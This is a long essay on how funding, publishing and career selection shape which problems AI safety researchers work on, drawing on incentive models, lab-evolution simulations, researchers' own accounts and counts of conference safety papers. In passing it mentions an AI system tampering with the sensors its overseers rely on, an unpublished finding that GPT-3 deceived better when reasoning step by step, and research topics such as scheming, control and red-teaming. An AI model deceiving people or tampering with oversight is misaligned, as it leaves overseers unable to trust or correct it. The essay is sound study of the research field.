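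About two years later, one commenter saw significant movement toward academic publishing. The programs' reports fit this. LessWrong posts were the most common type of publication among MATS alumni from before 2024, whereas MATS now lists papers and citations first when it describes its fellows' output. But this could also be because better language models to experiment on made papers easier to write, rather than because funders changed what they demanded.

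### When safety money attracts academics

Money can also pull researchers in the opposite direction, toward topics that safety funders like. The clearest example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal parts of a neural network to work out how it produces its answers. Safety researchers hope it will reveal whether a model is planning something its developers would not want. Academics who study language models had been asking related questions for years, often without any interest in catastrophic risk.

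In a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe wrote that demand for advisers had pushed some of these academics to embrace mechanistic interpretability. They joked, "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." An academic who changes direction for these reasons has shifted topics, as has a safety researcher who turns to malicious prompts to please reviewers.

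Other academics in the field, however, complained that the new mechanistic interpretability trainees did not engage with mainstream venues and so kept reinventing existing methods. Krueger thought publishing would solve this problem.

Whether the shift toward mechanistic interpretability was good for safety depends on whether the topic deserved so much attention. Dan Hendrycks considers the surge of interest misguided and attributes it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with the company. If he is right, the researchers who followed funders into the area made a mistake. Many others consider interpretability a promising way to detect deception, and in their view the funding worked as intended. Neither Hendrycks nor Saphra and Wiegreffe measured how many people moved because of funding, and some surely moved because the questions interested them.

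MATS knew it could affect the whole field in this way. In winter 2023–24 it had about 60 fellows and estimated that there were roughly 500 technical safety researchers. Interpretability featured in 52% of the fellows' presentations, and MATS decided to make it a smaller part of later programs.

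## How selection can change a field without anyone changing their mind

A MATS fellow who drops a hard question because she needs a paper by week twelve is adapting to a reward. A funder can get the same result without influencing anyone's choices. If it renews grants only for people who already prefer quick projects, the field will fill up with quick projects, even though everyone still in it works on what they think is best.

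### Adapting to rewards

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out what happens when an employer can measure only part of what an employee does. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

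Opponents of paying teachers bonuses for test scores could be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. A teacher has limited attention, and each hour she spends on one task makes an extra hour on another harder for her. A bonus may make her work longer, but it also leads her to spend less time on everything the test leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for any measurable task that competes with it for attention.

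Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a careless job is worthless to her. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours for a flat fee, and he has no preference between speed and care, so he divides his hours as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, he puts all his hours into speed, so she does better to pay only the flat fee.

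This result depends on the tasks competing with each other. If practice at one made the other easier, a bonus for the measurable task would improve both. Some safety researchers think experiments make conceptual research easier by showing which suspected problems are real. The result also depends on the contractor doing some careful work without extra pay. A contractor who did nothing without a bonus would neglect the unmeasured task under any contract.

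A hiring committee can count a researcher's papers far more easily than it can tell how much the researcher has reduced the risk of catastrophe. No single employer sets a young researcher's rewards, so if one university stopped counting papers, its doctoral students would still need them to get jobs elsewhere.

Safety researchers also differ from the contractor in that most of them care which work they do. A simple model can include this. Suppose a researcher has to choose between a legible project that would do an amount of good *v*₁ and a more important one that would do *v*₂. Let *m* be how much she cares about each unit of good, and let *b* be the career bonus for the legible project. That project is worth *mv*₁ + *b* to her and the important one is worth *mv*₂, so she chooses the important one only if

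*m*(*v*₂ − *v*₁) > *b*.

If *v*₁ = 2, *v*₂ = 5 and *m* = 1, the important project has an advantage of 3. She chooses it if the other project's career bonus is 2 but not if it is 4. A colleague who cares twice as much about impact (*m* = 2) sees an advantage of 6 and chooses the important project in both cases.

If researchers' values of *m* are spread evenly between 0 and 3, 78% would choose the important project with a bonus of 2, and 56% with a bonus of 4. Doubling the bonus therefore moves about a fifth of the field to legible work. The researchers who switch care moderately about impact, since those who care least were already doing legible work and those who care most still choose the important project.

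The model also limits how much good any one researcher gives up. She switches only if the important project's advantage, *v*₂ − *v*₁, is less than *b*/*m*. With a bonus of 4, someone with *m* = 1 never gives up more than 4 units of good, and someone with *m* = 2 never gives up more than 2. Large losses therefore must come from people who care little about impact, or from many people each giving up a little.

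These conclusions depend on some strong assumptions:

- **She knows how valuable each project is.** An important project worth 5 might really be a 10% chance of achieving 50. If she thinks the chance is only 4%, its expected value falls to 2, the same as the legible project, and even a tiny bonus will decide the matter. Honest doubts about whether a problem is solvable can therefore have as much effect as career pressure.
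- **Only legible work earns the bonus.** If she can turn the important question into an experiment without losing much of it, she can have both.
- **Her career has no effect on her later impact.** A paper now might get her a job in which she does important work for 20 years. Someone who cared only about impact might then choose the legible project first, though the plan works only if she later goes back to the important one.

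### Alice, Bob and the grant renewal

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that most people in AI safety work on easy problems instead of ones that might decide whether humanity survives, and that the main reason is selection. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

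In his story, Alice and Bob are new alignment researchers who have just finished computer science degrees. Each gets a short grant or a place in a program such as MATS. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He produces some small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

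Alice might instead have kept trying until she burned out, or until her funders noticed that she had produced nothing. In each case there is one fewer person working on ELK. Nobody has to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress on something, but they can hardly tell whether his work affects humanity's chances of survival.

Differences in who stays add up quickly. Suppose 100 people start on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. After each grant, 80% of those on easy problems continue, compared with 50% of those on hard problems. The rest give up or lose their funding.

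| Grants completed | On easy problems | On hard problems | Share on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 2 | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| 3 | 51 | 13 | 80% |
| 4 | 41 | 6 | 87% |

These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out newcomers. If the same number of people joined each side every round, the field would settle at 71% on easy problems. If the number of newcomers doubled every round, it would settle at 56%, because most researchers would be too new to have been filtered much. Safety research has grown fast, so its senior researchers may be much more heavily filtered than the field as a whole.

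But newcomers tend to work on whatever their mentors work on. If they split between easy and hard problems in the same proportions as existing researchers, the ratio of easy to hard grows by 60% every round, and eventually almost no one works on hard problems.

Ideas can go through a similar filter. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who wants to be the first to build human-level AI but also needs a safety strategy. The company head consults two thoughtful advisers. One believes alignment is very difficult and incompatible with a race. The other's views, read generously, might sometimes permit racing. The company adopts a version of the second adviser's views that is friendlier to racing than the original. Neither adviser has changed their mind, but a large company's resources now support something like the second adviser's position.

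Wentworth thought selection was only part of the explanation. He also described Carol, who starts on ELK and realizes that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards she may say that the easier version will help a little, or that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thought, she doesn't consider whether her work is useful, because the people around her act as if it is.

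Like the researcher in the first model, Carol changes topic, but she does so because having nowhere to start is uncomfortable, without weighing a career bonus against the good she could do. This explanation is hard to test. Wentworth expects anyone who flinches from a hard problem to find a new justification whenever someone refutes the old one, but a researcher with good reasons for her choice would also keep defending it.

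### Labs that inherit their methods

The best-known formal model of this kind of selection concerns careless methods rather than easy topics. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated 100 laboratories that test hypotheses and publish what they find. All the scientists are honest, and no lab changes its methods. The population changes only because labs close and new ones replace them.

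Each lab has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort reduces false positives but slows the lab's work. In each round, a lab starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. It detects a true effect with probability *W* and wrongly confirms a false hypothesis with probability *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Only 10% of new hypotheses are true, and a lab can publish a new finding only if the finding is positive.

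With *W* fixed at 0.8, a careful lab with an effort of 75 starts a study in 62.5% of rounds and confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. A careless lab with an effort of 15 starts a study in 76.5% of rounds and confirms 20% of the false hypotheses it tests. The careful lab therefore publishes a new finding in about 8% of rounds, and the careless lab in about 20%. About 36% of the careful lab's published findings are false, compared with 69% of the careless lab's.

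In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, one lab closes after each round, usually an old one. The most successful of ten randomly chosen labs then founds a new lab with nearly the same methods, much as a professor's student might. Over a million rounds, average effort collapsed and false findings came to outnumber true ones.

They compared this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations because longer-necked animals left more offspring, not because any animal stretched its neck. They thought that real scientists probably also respond to incentives directly, and that deliberately copying successful labs would only speed the process up.

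Having labs repeat each other's studies slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were repeats and the original lab's penalty for a failed repeat was 100 times its gain from publishing. Some careless labs avoided being caught by luck, and these were the most successful labs, so they founded the new ones.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, confirmed the main result with a new program that Kohrt wrote without seeing the original code. They also found a bug that had made the original program ignore changes in how often each lab repeated earlier studies. In the corrected version, labs briefly did almost nothing but repeat earlier studies before going back to careless new research, and their effort still collapsed.

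The result also holds without a winner-takes-all contest. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) let any lab start a new one, with a probability proportional to its number of papers, and the decline was only slightly less dramatic.

The effect of selection depends on what labs can do. In the model in *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), labs could spend effort on theory, which helped them choose hypotheses that were more likely to be true. This option led to better science despite the pressure to publish. Theory was useful in the model because it led to hypotheses that labs could test. Conceptual research on present-day AI might be useful in the same way, but an argument about systems that do not exist yet can take years to lead to an experiment.

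These simulated labs do not choose between easy and hard topics. Smaldino and McElreath suggest that the same pressure could leave researchers who pursue complex questions without jobs, but they did not model this. Selection requires that people differ, that their differences affect who stays, and that newcomers resemble those who stayed. The story of Alice and Bob meets the first two conditions, which is enough to change one generation of researchers. The change lasts into later generations only if newcomers also take up the topics of those who remain.

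Smaldino and McElreath also point out that real careers depend not only on the number of papers but also on how important the topic is and what colleagues think of the work. If safety funders can recognize an important question and will pay for slow work on it, Alice's chance of renewal may be close to Bob's.

### Whether the filter removes the right people

Wentworth grants that selection would favor easy problems whether or not they were the right ones to work on. He assumes that most of the field is working on the wrong ones and refers readers to other essays for the argument. His account of selection can therefore explain how a field might go wrong, but it is not evidence that AI safety has.

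Many readers thought it hadn't, or not to that extent. In a later review, one called much of what he criticized "correct prioritization by tractability". Another said that about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem. A third objected to the example itself, arguing that the known theoretical objections to ELK and debate don't rule out either. If Bob's research on debate turns out to matter, the funders were right to keep paying him.

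One commenter drew an analogy with AI itself, where work that experts dismiss as shallow can turn out to be the way forward. As neural networks improved, it became steadily harder for critics to claim that they had learned only the surface of language and were no progress toward real understanding. Academics also looked down on making models bigger, because it wasn't novel. According to the commenter, many of them disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how performance improves with scale.

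The analogy also partly supports Wentworth, because it shows that a field's tastes can be a poor guide to what will work. But the people who believed in bigger models could eventually show they were right by building them, while someone with a neglected idea about controlling superhuman AI may not be able to test it until it is too late to use the result.

Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem does not have to look like a direct attack on it, and that most work in any field is poor. He complained that in alignment the poor work spreads best. He proposed judging research by whether it would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem and AI systems had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. By this standard he was fairly positive about interpretability. He thought most of the work was poor, but that the field might be on track to handle the core problems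 if it had about ten times as much time as it seemed to have.

Working on easy problems can also lead researchers to hard ones. One participant who shared many of Wentworth's worries thought that the field as it stood in 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by working through easy ones, but that this would take far too long. Researchers often told Wentworth that their work might become one part of a larger solution. He replied that it is hard to design a useful part for a solution whose details nobody knows, and that they had not tried to do so.

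The objection that theory lacks feedback is harder to answer. People are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning that they can't check against reality, and several commenters thought theoretical alignment research had suffered from this. Theorists disagree about which parts of the problem are hard, so most of them must be wrong about at least some of it. One commenter guessed that researchers had lost as much by persisting with failing agendas as by working on easy problems. If so, the filter removes some people who ought to stop.

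Wentworth answered that some people do make headway on the hard parts. He meant researchers with roughly a physics postdoc's technical knowledge, who can often borrow a tool from another subject, and he gave the participants at ILIAD, a theoretical alignment conference, as an example. He did not say what they had achieved. One of the conference's organizers thought his blanket dismissal of other research was silly. Another participant argued that hard thinking gives plenty of feedback by itself, since one can often tell whether an idea makes sense. But Alice can also feel that an idea makes sense when it doesn't.

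Even if Alice was right to stop, the field may lose what she learned. She now understands ELK much better, but unlike Bob's results, her failure probably doesn't get written up. The next newcomer may spend the same few months discovering the same difficulty.

### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Paper counts alone cannot show whether people changed topics or left. Suppose that 50 of a field's 100 researchers work on hard problems, and four years later only 30 do. Twenty of them may have switched to easier problems, or 20 may have left and been replaced by newcomers working on easier problems, while nobody switched. Liu and colleagues' model of authors and reviewers has the same ambiguity. In it, the share *x* of authors doing acceptance-oriented research changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*)(α + β*y*), where α + β*y* is how much they gain by doing it. The model assumes that authors imitate whatever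 succeeds, but the equation would be the same if no author ever switched, exploratory authors left more often, and newcomers copied those who remained.

Data on individual researchers can distinguish adaptation from filtering. If researchers are adapting, each person's topics should change when their rewards do. For example, they might choose professionally safer questions just before applying for jobs and return to riskier ones once they have tenure. In a confidential survey, they should admit to preferring other work. If filtering is responsible, people who stay should show no such pattern and report little preference for other work, but those who leave should have been working on harder problems than those who stay.

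A change of topic doesn't prove that a researcher adapted to career rewards, though. In Wentworth's story, Alice moved from ELK to governance because she had learned something about the problem, and she may still consider it the most important one. Attributing such moves to career rewards would require showing that people who faced stronger rewards moved more often than similar people who faced weaker ones.

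Selection can also affect what people choose to work on. If Alice's successors see that 80% of people on easy problems keep their funding and only 50% of people on hard ones do, the 30-point difference becomes part of the career bonus in the first model. For a student who values another grant at 12 units, that difference is worth 3.6 units, which is more than the important project's advantage of 3 in the earlier example. She would therefore choose the easy problem before any funder could turn her down.

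Funders could undo adaptation fairly quickly, because researchers who had only been responding to the bonus could return to the work they preferred. Filtering takes longer to undo. If funders began renewing both groups at 80% after the fourth grant in the table, the 41 people on easy problems and 6 on hard ones would shrink at the same rate, so the split would stay at 87% to 13% until new people arrived. Those newcomers would have few senior researchers on the hard problems to learn from.

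## What safety researchers say about career pressure

Asking researchers is the most direct way to find out whether they adapt to career rewards. Many safety researchers have written about their careers, mostly on AI safety forums, and others have given interviews. They often describe pressure from reviewers, advisers or colleagues, but are much vaguer about what it made them do.

### Krueger's account, from 2013 to 2026

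David Krueger, the Montreal professor who wanted safety funding to depend on legible work, was already worried that AI might cause human extinction when he began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013. In a series of posts from 2026, he recalled keeping fairly quiet at first because he didn't know how people would react. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen once AI became superhuman, he said it would probably eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

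Krueger soon stopped keeping quiet. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk into the news, Yoshua Bengio, one of Krueger's supervisors, sent their research group an article criticizing an open letter about it. Krueger replied that he mostly agreed with the alarmists. The discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, who now campaigns on the same risks. By 2016 Krueger found other researchers polite but uninterested, and they would tell him his work sounded cool and then talk about their own.

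*AI x-risk reduction: why I chose academia over industry* (March 2021) explains why its author was taking a tenure-track job at Cambridge. He estimated that a professor could train about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. He also expected tenure to make it safer to speak out, disliked coding, and didn't want a boss. He acknowledged that companies had more resources and that their staff might influence the first very advanced systems. He did not mention publication pressure as a reason for either choice. One reader replied that good research might do more for the field's growth than mentoring, since ordinary doctoral programs already provide mentors.

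By September 2022, Krueger had talked to many people choosing between academia and industry. Besides short timelines and access to large models, they often gave as a reason to prefer industry that academic incentives favored topics less relevant to catastrophic risk. He agreed that "the incentives are real" and thought it might be worth going along with them to some extent to get a faculty job. But he thought safety work was becoming easier to publish, and that a student with the right adviser could have almost total freedom. He remembered his own graduate studies as hard mainly because few people around him understood or cared about catastrophic risk. He suggested that students who care about it try to study in the same place.

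In posts from 2026, Krueger wrote that as large language models made alignment commercially useful, students began to want to work on it, but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He said he had seen the same thing happen in the early days of deep learning. Even after alignment became respectable, he wrote, safety researchers had to present the rest of the field with a "sanitized" version that left out extinction. People who worried about extinction would drop hints to see how a colleague reacted. Krueger also told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, researchers "feared for their careers if they talked about it".

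Almost all of this concerns what people felt able to say. Krueger doesn't report giving up a topic, and he got a post at Cambridge after years of arguing openly. He may be an exception, since anyone who argued as openly and failed to get a job would be less likely to have an audience now. His evidence about other people's fears is secondhand. He also had a reason to emphasize the taboo when he wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), because he was campaigning to stop the development of superintelligent AI. He was then the founding chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit set up to help society confront AI's risks.

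### The five-year forecast

In 2022 Krueger also saw "a good chance" that within about five years, safety would be mainstream enough to be a good career move for an academic. That period has nine months left, but there is already a good deal of evidence about whether he was right.

Safety has become mainstream. *Whose Safety?* found growth in accepted papers, which is one sign of this. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel toward someone trying to recruit them to a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has no trouble attracting students.

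It is harder to tell whether safety is a good career move. A popular topic helps professors recruit good students, but it also means those students face more competition. Kelly Bene (2026) cites a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 places in safety research fellowships this year. A 2025 estimate counted about 1,100 full-time positions at organizations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, though it may have missed a few thousand others. Kelly Bene could not determine what share of people pursuing safety careers have stable jobs. The academic hiring studies by Luo and by Miserocchi and colleagues don't separate safety researchers from others. Settling the question would require comparing safety candidates with equally productive candidates from other areas.

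Whether Krueger's forecast comes true also depends on what counts as safety. If he is right that AI safety became respectable by leaving out extinction, the forecast could hold for safety in the broad sense but not for questions about catastrophic risk.

### Doctoral students with regrets

Alex Turner began a doctorate in 2016 and worked on computational chemistry. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), he recalled deciding that he would rather risk expulsion than miss a 2018 internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. That decision gave him the courage to find a new adviser who would let him work on safety, whatever happened to his funding. His biggest change of topic therefore went against his career incentives.

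He next worked on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from causing large side effects, and proved theorems about when AI systems would tend to seek power. By the end of his doctorate, NeurIPS had selected two of his papers as spotlights, a distinction it gives to a minority of accepted papers. But he thought he should have stopped working on both topics "way earlier".

Turner didn't blame conferences for this. He had felt insecure about his credentials when he entered the field, so he set out to become respected. He came to worry about upvotes on LessWrong and about leaving any opening for critics. In 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, suggested that he put together a complete picture of the alignment problem. The idea made Turner uncomfortable. He told himself it made more sense to read more papers first, and he kept working on well-defined problems because proving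 new theorems felt good.

This is close to Wentworth's story of Carol, who turns back from a hard problem because she has nowhere to start. But conferences also accept a good theorem more readily than a rough picture of the whole problem. Career rewards and comfort pushed Turner in the same direction, and he may be unable to tell how much each mattered.

Some readers doubted that Turner had made a mistake. One had often referred DeepMind researchers to his paper on power-seeking, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for them than earlier work on the same idea. Another, drawing on their own doctorate, thought beginners are right to build up credibility carefully so that they can later use it to support a risky idea. Turner did this in 2022, when he decided to promote a colleague's new approach to alignment even though he expected to look a little silly. He gave the approach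 about a 5% chance of leading fairly directly to a solution.

Turner's view of his own work continued to change. In October 2024 he wrote fondly about impact measures and remembered steering his own research as "lovely". By then he was stressing that he had expected AI to take a longer path through robotics and reinforcement learning, but language models had arrived instead. On this account, his choice of topic looks more like a reasonable bet that failed than like giving in to social pressure.

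In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, someone who quit a German doctoral program in AI safety describes more familiar academic pressures. The writer found that academics often react to a project idea by asking whether it would make a publishable and popular paper. Supervisors also limit what students do, because a student is unlikely to pursue an idea her supervisor hates. Before starting, the writer had resolved to reconsider the doctorate later, and by then they were unhappy, unproductive and no longer believed their work would have an impact.

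This writer is unusual in mentioning ideas they abandoned. They and some people they knew regularly thought of experiments that they never ran because they lacked computing power, so a conference eager to publish those experiments would have made no difference.

Some of the harshest criticism comes from a neighboring field. In *How to PhD*, an MIT graduate student who works on catastrophic biological risks called academic incentives "nefarious and horrible" and warned that they "will poison your brain". A reader replied that this had happened to them. They had gradually forgotten why they had entered their program, and had realized it only a month before. If this is common, surveys of doctoral students will underestimate how much their research topics shift, because the most affected students will no longer compare their work with what they once wanted to do.

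### Students with more freedom

Adam Gleave described a very different experience in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024). He had almost complete control over his time, and his adviser wanted him to do high-quality research, not merely publish. He doubted he would ever again have time to study a subject so deeply. People in the safety community were often surprised that he was doing a doctorate, and more surprised that he was enjoying it. His criticism of academic incentives applied less to programs where other students or professors cared about alignment.

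Students can reduce the pressure by choosing whom they work with. One student about to start their fourth year had picked committee members who were easy to get along with and seemed receptive to long-term concerns. The same student advised others to work on alignment in their free time until they could show that they had new ideas, and then to seek funding to do it full-time. This avoids conflict with an adviser but means doing two kinds of research at once.

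In *How to do a PhD in AI Safety*, a doctoral student warns others not to be "co-opted by standard academic incentives", since the most important work may not lead to more papers. The student also tells them to publish in venues that matter, and to consider changing how they frame their ideas, but not the topic, to suit the tastes of senior academics whose help they want.

The student also passes on an argument for sometimes switching to a topic the wider community cares about, because people may then be more willing to listen to a researcher's own ideas later. The danger is that she absorbs the community's priorities without noticing, as the reader with the "poisoned" brain had done. The student compiled most of the advice from other people, so it is better evidence of what doctoral students tell each other than of any one student's experience.

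### Pressure inside the safety field

People who work outside universities also describe career pressures. A software engineer who joined an early MATS program wrote in late 2023 that getting into MATS had become the goal, when the goal should have been doing good research on a particular subject. The engineer applied to a wide range of mentors who seemed likely to accept. Two accepted, but the engineer wasn't very excited about the work and got little done.

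The engineer then turned to mechanistic interpretability and applied to MATS again. During a two-week trial project, the engineer realized that this kind of research was a poor fit, but had already accepted six months of funding for an interpretability project. The engineer eventually became useful by doing engineering tasks for a more experienced researcher. An attractive program and an existing grant were enough to keep someone on unsuitable topics for months, even without anyone counting papers.

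The same account describes a finished result that went unpublished. In a day or two, the engineer and another fellow had found that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, was better at deceiving when asked to reason step by step. Their mentor asked them not to publish because he feared the result would help people build more capable AI. The engineer disagreed about the danger but complied. In a count of publications, this would look the same as a project dropped for career reasons.

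Some university researchers may now work on safety because it is fashionable. Krueger wrote that most of the AI researchers who took up alignment around 2020 did not seriously engage with the risk of extinction and were interested because alignment methods worked on language models. If some of them would have preferred to work on something else, their move to alignment was also a topic shift.

### Two sets of interviews

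*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts held between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Nine experts thought it had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. Eight thought it was too insular, including two who wanted more contact with academia. Four thought too many people deferred to a few leading figures. Pressure to publish was not one of the main themes.

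A lack of pressure is only one possible explanation for this. McLean asked about the community's strategy, not the experts' own careers. McLean also chose them partly for their seniority, so many had presumably stopped worrying about getting a first job. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the field's early theoretical work, was available for an interview. Krueger, Gleave and Turner were all among the 17, so the interviews are not independent of the accounts above.

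One of the experts, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", gave a reason for preferring experiments that is unrelated to careers. He told McLean that the best safety work was now all empirical because models had become so much more capable. Three or four years earlier, he said, researchers had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best they could do. If most researchers who moved from theory to experiments agree with him, they would have moved even without career pressure, so their move does not count as topic shift.

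In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Only three were already working on alignment, all in academia, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*. The interviews are therefore better evidence about people who might join the field than about those already in it.

Of the 55 researchers who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more about it, or need a more specific research question or incentives. Some of the others weren't interested because they had different priorities and skills, and some wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems first. Gates was less likely to ask people who had already rejected the arguments for worrying about AI, so 24% probably overstates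 the interest among AI researchers at the time.

Career rewards were therefore only one of several obstacles. Researchers who doubt that the problem exists will avoid it even if papers on it are easy to publish. Researchers also wanted specific questions and present-day examples, which helps explain why Amodei and his co-authors, and later Hendrycks, presented safety as a list of technical problems.

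### What the accounts leave out

Seven of the accounts contain enough detail to compare what people say happened to their own work.

| Account | Position | Pressure described | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger, 2021–2026 | Professor | Incentives to work on less relevant topics; a taboo on discussing extinction | No change of topic; says others hid their concerns |
| Turner, 2022 | Finishing a doctorate | Desire for respect; fear of criticism | Stayed too long on two topics |
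| *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* | Had quit a doctorate | Publishability; supervisors' opinions; too little computing power | Did not run some experiments, for lack of computing power |
| Reader of *How to PhD* | Current or recent doctoral student | Academic incentives | Forgot the reasons for starting |
| Gleave, 2024 | Had finished a doctorate | Little | Explored what seemed interesting and important |
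| *How to do a PhD in AI Safety* | Doctoral student | Academic incentives | No change of topic; advises framing ideas to suit senior academics |
| Software engineer, 2023 | MATS fellow, then grant recipient | Getting into a program; an existing grant | Spent months on unsuitable topics |

None of the seven names a safety project they dropped because it would have been hard to publish or bad for their career. Turner and the engineer name topics they stayed on too long, and the writer who quit the German program doesn't say which experiments they abandoned. The former OpenAI employee who told Transformer that people avoided projects they might not be able to publish gave no example either.

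Seven accounts are too few to show that safety researchers rarely drop important projects for career reasons. Suppose a third of them had done so and would mention it when writing about their careers. A random sample of seven researchers would still include none of that third about 6% of the time, since (2/3)⁷ ≈ 0.06. If the share were a tenth, this would happen about 48% of the time. Also, nobody asked these seven people to list the projects they had given up.

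Researchers who write publicly about career pressure aren't a random sample. Some may post to warn others after quitting a doctorate, or to recommend one after doing well in it. A researcher who drifted toward mainstream topics and is content there has little reason to write anything, and people who left safety research for an unrelated job are unlikely to post about it on a safety forum. These accounts may therefore leave out the people whose research careers changed most.

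Hindsight also makes these accounts less reliable. Anyone who has quit a program has a reason to remember its faults, and blaming incentives for a disappointing project is more flattering than blaming a lack of good ideas. On the other hand, a researcher may not want to admit that she chose a topic to get a job. Turner's changing view of impact measures shows how much an explanation can shift within two years, even when someone is trying hard to be honest.

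Many of the most confident statements about career pressure are general arguments rather than first-hand accounts. *The role of academia in AI Safety* argues that publishing papers forces researchers to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. One commenter objected that publishing leads them to study what they can do with present-day systems and to pick subproblems they can solve quickly. The writer and the commenter largely agree on how the pressure affects researchers' choice of problems but disagree about whether that effect is good. Neither gives an example of a project that they or anyone they knew had changed because of it.

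Records made in advance would be more reliable than memories. When doctoral students enroll, they could write down the questions they most want to answer. Five years later, someone could compare each list with the student's papers and ask about any question the papers don't address. Some students would say, as Hubinger might, that they had found a better way to study the problem, and others might have forgotten listing the question.

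## What safety work the machine learning conferences publish

If publication and career rewards favor work that is easy to evaluate, safety papers at the main conferences should mostly report experiments, and conceptual research should appear mainly in workshops, preprints and forum posts. Counts of published papers fit this prediction fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence that any researcher changed topic.

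### Topics at the main conferences

The most complete count is *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those from this month's NeurIPS. A language model read each title and abstract and classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, with separate categories for fairness and for truthfulness and reliability. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 6.1% in 2025, close to the 6.4% in *Whose Safety?*, and reached 8.3% in 2026. Most of the growth came after 2023, as the number of safety papers rose from 101 that year to 999 in 2026.

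The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding tampered inputs) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its failures) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% |
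| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations (theory of goals and decisions) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Six other topics | 134 | 6% |

The six largest topics make up 89% of the papers. Researchers working on them can usually report a score, such as how often an attack succeeds or how often people prefer a model's answers. Agent foundations and strategy, probably the two topics closest to conceptual research, have 35 papers between them, or 1.5% of the total.

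Some of the small counts are misleading because each paper could count toward only one topic. A paper about monitoring a model that its developers don't trust might count toward monitoring, which has 53 papers, instead of control, which has 9.

There is also no reliable figure for the share of safety papers about catastrophic risk. The team that did the count wanted to score papers on this, but found that language models judged it badly and people sometimes disagreed. A red-teaming paper, for example, may be about bioweapons or rude chatbots.

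### What AI companies publish

AI companies can post safety papers on their own websites without peer review, so their output is a useful comparison for conference papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorized 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It included only research on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse.

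Better ways of using human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, mechanistic interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13%, and safety evaluations for 11%. Only one paper was about model organisms, which are simple demonstrations of deception or other worrying behavior that researchers can test remedies on. None was about risks from interactions between AI systems or controlling a model that may be misaligned.

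Human feedback and interpretability made up 63% of the companies' papers. The mix at the conferences is similar, with the nearest topics (alignment training, scalable oversight and interpretability) making up 55%. The companies had their own reasons to favor such research. Delaney and colleagues considered whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Training on human feedback, for example, had commercial value whether or not conferences accepted papers on it.

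Delaney and colleagues expected companies to remain uninterested in model organisms, "safety by design" (building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs), and interactions between AI systems. They thought these topics might progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics took them up. The main conferences have published only five papers on model organisms in eight years.

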